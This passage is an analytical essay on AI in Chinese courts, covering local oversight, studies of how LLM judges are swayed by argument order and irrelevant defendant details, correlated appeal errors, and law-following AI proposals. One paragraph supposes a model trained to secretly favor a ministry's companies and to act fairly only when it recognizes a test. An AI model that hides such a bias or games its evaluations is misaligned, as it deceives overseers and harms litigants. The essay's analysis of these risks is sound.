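In many cases, the facts aren't in dispute. A bank's records usually show what a borrower owes, so establishing the facts is hardly a bottleneck, and the routine could change without anyone announcing it. Shenzhen's judges have been able to question an AI agent since 2026. The courts rule out one-click conclusions, but a judge could get close to one by asking the agent which side has the better evidence. Liu's forecast may therefore describe the official rules for longer than it describes what judges do.

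### Records, aims and exceptions

Local people produce most of what the central government knows about a case. More sensors and cross-checks would help when a fact is also recorded outside the court, such as in a bank transfer, a land registration or a satellite image of a building. AI could routinely compare all of these for a few cents or dollars per case. Officials would probably interfere with the sensors, as they did with the pollution monitors, but lying would still become harder.

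When a vice president asked a judge to see what she could do about a wage award, the conversation left no such trace. Microphones in every office could have caught it, and AI could listen to all the recordings. The technology for this mostly exists, but it is doubtful that Party leaders, who also give instructions in private, would accept a permanent record of their own conversations. Some counties reportedly switched off Zero Trust, which suggests that local officials would also resist being recorded if they had a say.

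Local staff also choose what the software looks for. According to Jia, Shanghai-style digital courts develop their tools from the bottom up. They break down the data on a particular problem, build a model of it and embed the result in the case platform. A capable national model could replace many of these tools. Beijing would then depend less on local choices, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that went into them.

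Better sensors don't resolve vague or conflicting orders. Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*, points out that each section title in the court's report highlights how the courts "implement the spirit" of Party policies. Separate sections cover security, development and quality of life. Suppose a factory owes wages to 300 workers and will close if it has to pay at once. Ordering payment would help the workers, but giving the factory time would protect their jobs and the local economy, and either decision could cause a protest.

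A capable model could predict the consequences better than most judges, and might even guess what the leaders would say if asked. That would solve the problem when leaders have a clear preference they haven't communicated, but not when they have no preference or disagree. In those cases, someone still has to decide how long workers should wait for their wages to save a given number of jobs. At present a county judge can decide this quietly, and superiors can praise or blame her afterward. With a national model, Beijing would have to choose in advance. Some leaders would like the extra control, but others probably benefit from leaving the question open.

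The Party's wish to intervene in individual cases limits automation partly because current tools are weak. A change to today's models affects all similar cases, so a leader who wants one exception has to ask a person. A more capable model could follow an instruction about one bank or one village in every case involving it, without a phone call or a witness. Stronger AI would therefore make rulers less dependent on officials for this kind of intervention.

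Whether AI weakens local officials' influence over courts depends heavily on who can give it instructions, so a more capable model wouldn't settle the question. If only Beijing can instruct it, mayors lose much of their influence. But favoritism becomes easier than it is now if every local political-legal committee can log in and add a note.

### Someone to blame, someone to enforce

The Supreme People's Court bans AI from replacing judges regardless of how good the technology is, and Jia likewise says the judge's primary role must not change at any stage of building digital courts. Making a model more capable also wouldn't make it possible to demote or imprison it. Beijing also benefits from having thousands of judges to blame. A wrongful conviction in a county court is now the judge's fault, but if a national model had decided the case, people would blame whoever ran the model.

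The need for someone to blame protects judges' jobs better than their discretion, because it only guarantees that a human signs the judgment. Officials in Shanghai already have a reason to follow the software, since doing so helps them avoid blame. That reason would be much stronger if the model were right more often than the judge and everyone knew it. Most judges would then sign whatever the model proposed, and would remain responsible for decisions they had little practical freedom to change.

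Part of enforcement is moving money, which software can do if the law lets it instruct banks directly. Software can't make a tenant leave a hotel or seize a machine from a locked factory. Robots might eventually do both, but Beijing would then depend on the people who maintain and direct them. Beijing could also send officers from another city who have no ties to the local government, which would take money and political will but not AI.

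### Persuading an AI judge

If AI decided cases, the parties would try to influence it. A good judge is open to argument but doesn't simply side with the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, tests how well AI judges meet this standard.

Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty AI judges, some of them the same model with different settings, then received a short statement of the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side. Each advocate was assigned to sides at random, so it should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference.

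The advocates' skill affected every AI judge's decisions. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Its win rate was 66–79% with large closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and highest with a DeepSeek chat model. The 63% rate, from a small OpenAI model, seems to reflect guessing more than independent judgment, since reversing the order of the arguments changed the model's answer in 58% of trials.

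For the large closed models, reversing the order changed 11–18% of results, though some of those changes may be random. Without any arguments, one Gemini judge gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same case could disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), which is more than the 11% that changed when the order was reversed. A Claude judge gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs could disagree at most 6% of the time. Reversing the order changed 18% of its results, so the order probably did matter for that judge.

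One-sided arguments had a larger effect. When Suttle and Lillis showed the judges only an argument against their original decision, the GPT-5.1 and large Gemini judges changed it in 7–19% of trials, compared with about 80% for two small Gemini judges and 74–93% for large open models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family. The Qwen result matters for China because Sprick traces the Faxin model's underlying technology to Qwen. A worker without a lawyer may give the model hardly any argument to weigh against the company's, and an official who could add a note to the file would have an advantage like the company's.

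These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be harder to sway. Suttle and Lillis also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the effects should be much smaller in a routine loan dispute. They didn't test human judges on the same arguments, and good lawyers quite possibly sway people just as much. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180, but neither ranked GPT-4o last. The AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive advocate, so lawyers may have to learn what convinces models as well as people.

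Some of this would be easy to fix. A court could run each case through the AI twice, with the arguments in a different order, and send the case to a human if the answers differed. It could also give both parties the same AI advocate, which might leave a worker better off than she is today.

### Biases that come with accuracy

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether details that shouldn't matter change the sentence an AI gives. They took the facts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions. The details covered 65 features, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out cases where a feature was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery trial.

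Researchers ran 15 models at the setting that minimizes randomness. On average, altering a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of judgments. To separate bias from noise, they checked whether sentences moved consistently in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model, so at a 10% significance level about 10 would look like bias by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had significantly more than chance would explain. The biases often resembled those other researchers have found in real courts, with harsher sentences for people registered as rural residents and lighter ones for women.

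Newer and larger models were no fairer, and models that predicted judges' actual sentences more accurately were more biased. A model that gets better at predicting what judges do also gets better at reproducing their prejudices, so more capability won't remove this kind of bias if developers keep training models to match past sentences.

The study is weaker evidence about the best current models. Most of the models it tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step, although a DeepSeek reasoning model did no better. The models' prison sentences were off by an average of 65 months, too inaccurate for any sensible court to use. A statistically significant bias can also be small, and counting biased features doesn't show how many months each one added to a sentence.

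One of the most biased features was the type of pretrial restriction the authorities had placed on the suspect, such as detention. If an erroneously high risk score from Shanghai's 206 system led to detention, and a second model factored detention into the sentence, the same error could also make the sentence harsher.

Bias is easier to find in a model than in a human judge. A tester can give a model the same case a thousand times in an afternoon, changing only the defendant, which isn't possible with a judge. Chinese defendants would benefit only if courts let outsiders run such tests, or ran the tests themselves and acted on the results.

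### The same mistake everywhere

A national model would also weaken appeals, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges do. Suppose judges get 5% of cases wrong, every loser appeals, and an independent appeal judge misses 20% of the errors. Then 1% of cases end wrongly. If a model gets only 2% wrong, but the appeal court uses the same model and misses 90% of the errors, 1.8% end wrongly. The model's initial error rate would have to fall to about 1.1% to match the final results under judges.

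Using a different company's model for appeals would help, but less so if both models had learned from the same judgments. Once someone discovers a shared mistake, though, a single correction fixes it in about 3,500 courts, which would be much faster than retraining the judges.

Hidden control by the people who train the model becomes a more serious problem as models improve. With a simple tool, they can only bias results crudely, such as by showing some cases first, and the effect may be visible in the statistics. They could train a capable model to favor a ministry's companies only when the evidence was balanced, and to write convincing reasons each time. A tester could change the company's name and see whether the result changed, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, but would have to guess which names mattered. If the model could recognize a test, it might treat the companies fairly during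 the test and favor them again afterward.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in government and other high-stakes jobs to refuse illegal orders. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within limits set by core parts of constitutional and criminal law. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that are loyal without these limits "AI henchmen".

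A human official who breaks the law for a superior may go to prison, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI agent has no such fear. An AI henchman would obey the law mainly to keep its boss out of trouble, and it would lose that reason if the boss had immunity or was unlikely to get caught. Punishing people afterward is also a weak safeguard in government because officials often have legal protection. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want lawful behavior built in from the start. They compare this with company law, which fines companies for breaking the law and also makes it a breach of duty for a director to have the company break it.

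*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical reply, notes that the proposal for law-following AI deliberately builds on ordinary agency law. That law assumes agents have their own duty to obey the law, so that a boss can't profit by getting someone else to break it. The proposal is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable".

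In a Chinese court, a law-following model should refuse to cut a wage award as a favor to a court president's relative. But it should allow a leader to supervise one of the Four Types of Cases through the official platform, because the 2021 rules permit this. It would therefore hold local officials to Beijing's rules without stopping Beijing from intervening, which is close to what the central leadership already wants from smart courts. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with the United States, where the constitution limits the president, but an AI that follows the law won't add limits in a country where the law puts few on its rulers.

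### Courts, police and armies

The power-concentration argument is mostly about people who might refuse to use force, and a judge's refusal is easier to get around than a soldier's. If a Chinese judge won't comply, the court's leader can change the panel or refer the case to the adjudication committee. A month's delay rarely matters to the central government, whereas if soldiers refuse to clear a square, even one night's delay may decide who governs the country. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, while the rights of civil servants are less clear. They also list flying military drones and giving orders to soldiers or police among the jobs governments might give to AI agents.

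Armies may also be easier to automate than courts in one respect, because the person in charge usually knows what counts as obedience. Rulers often can't say what the right judgment would be in a given case, which is why judges are hard to monitor. A general who orders a unit to hold a bridge can see whether it is there. Military AI does need machines that work in mud and under fire, and people to repair them, but the slow progress of automation in Chinese courts gives little reason to expect that armies will be slow to automate too.

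Police work falls in between. Detectives produce files, which Shanghai's software can check much as it checks court files. Officers on patrol make quick decisions that leave little record except perhaps a video, which AI could now review cheaply. Arrests still require people, who can choose to ignore an offense.

The courts are better evidence about tax offices, welfare agencies and licensing authorities. As in the courts, officials there apply general rules to facts that other people report, and their superiors struggle to tell a corrupt decision from a difficult one.
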